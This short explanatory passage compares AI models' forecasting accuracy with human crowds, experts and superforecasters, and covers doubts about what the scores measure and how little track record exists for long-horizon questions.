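AI models can also estimate the probabilities, at little cost. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested models on 464 questions and found that the best had better Brier scores than a human crowd but did clearly worse than a group of experts. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI had caught up with superforecasters. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, disputes what the scores measure, because on some questions the forecasters could see a prediction market's price,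 and none reliably beat it. Good Judgment adds that the questions settled so far are mostly short-term. A forecaster who asks an AI model whether memory will be scarce next quarter can check the model's record on similar questions, but there is hardly any such record for a bottleneck five years away.
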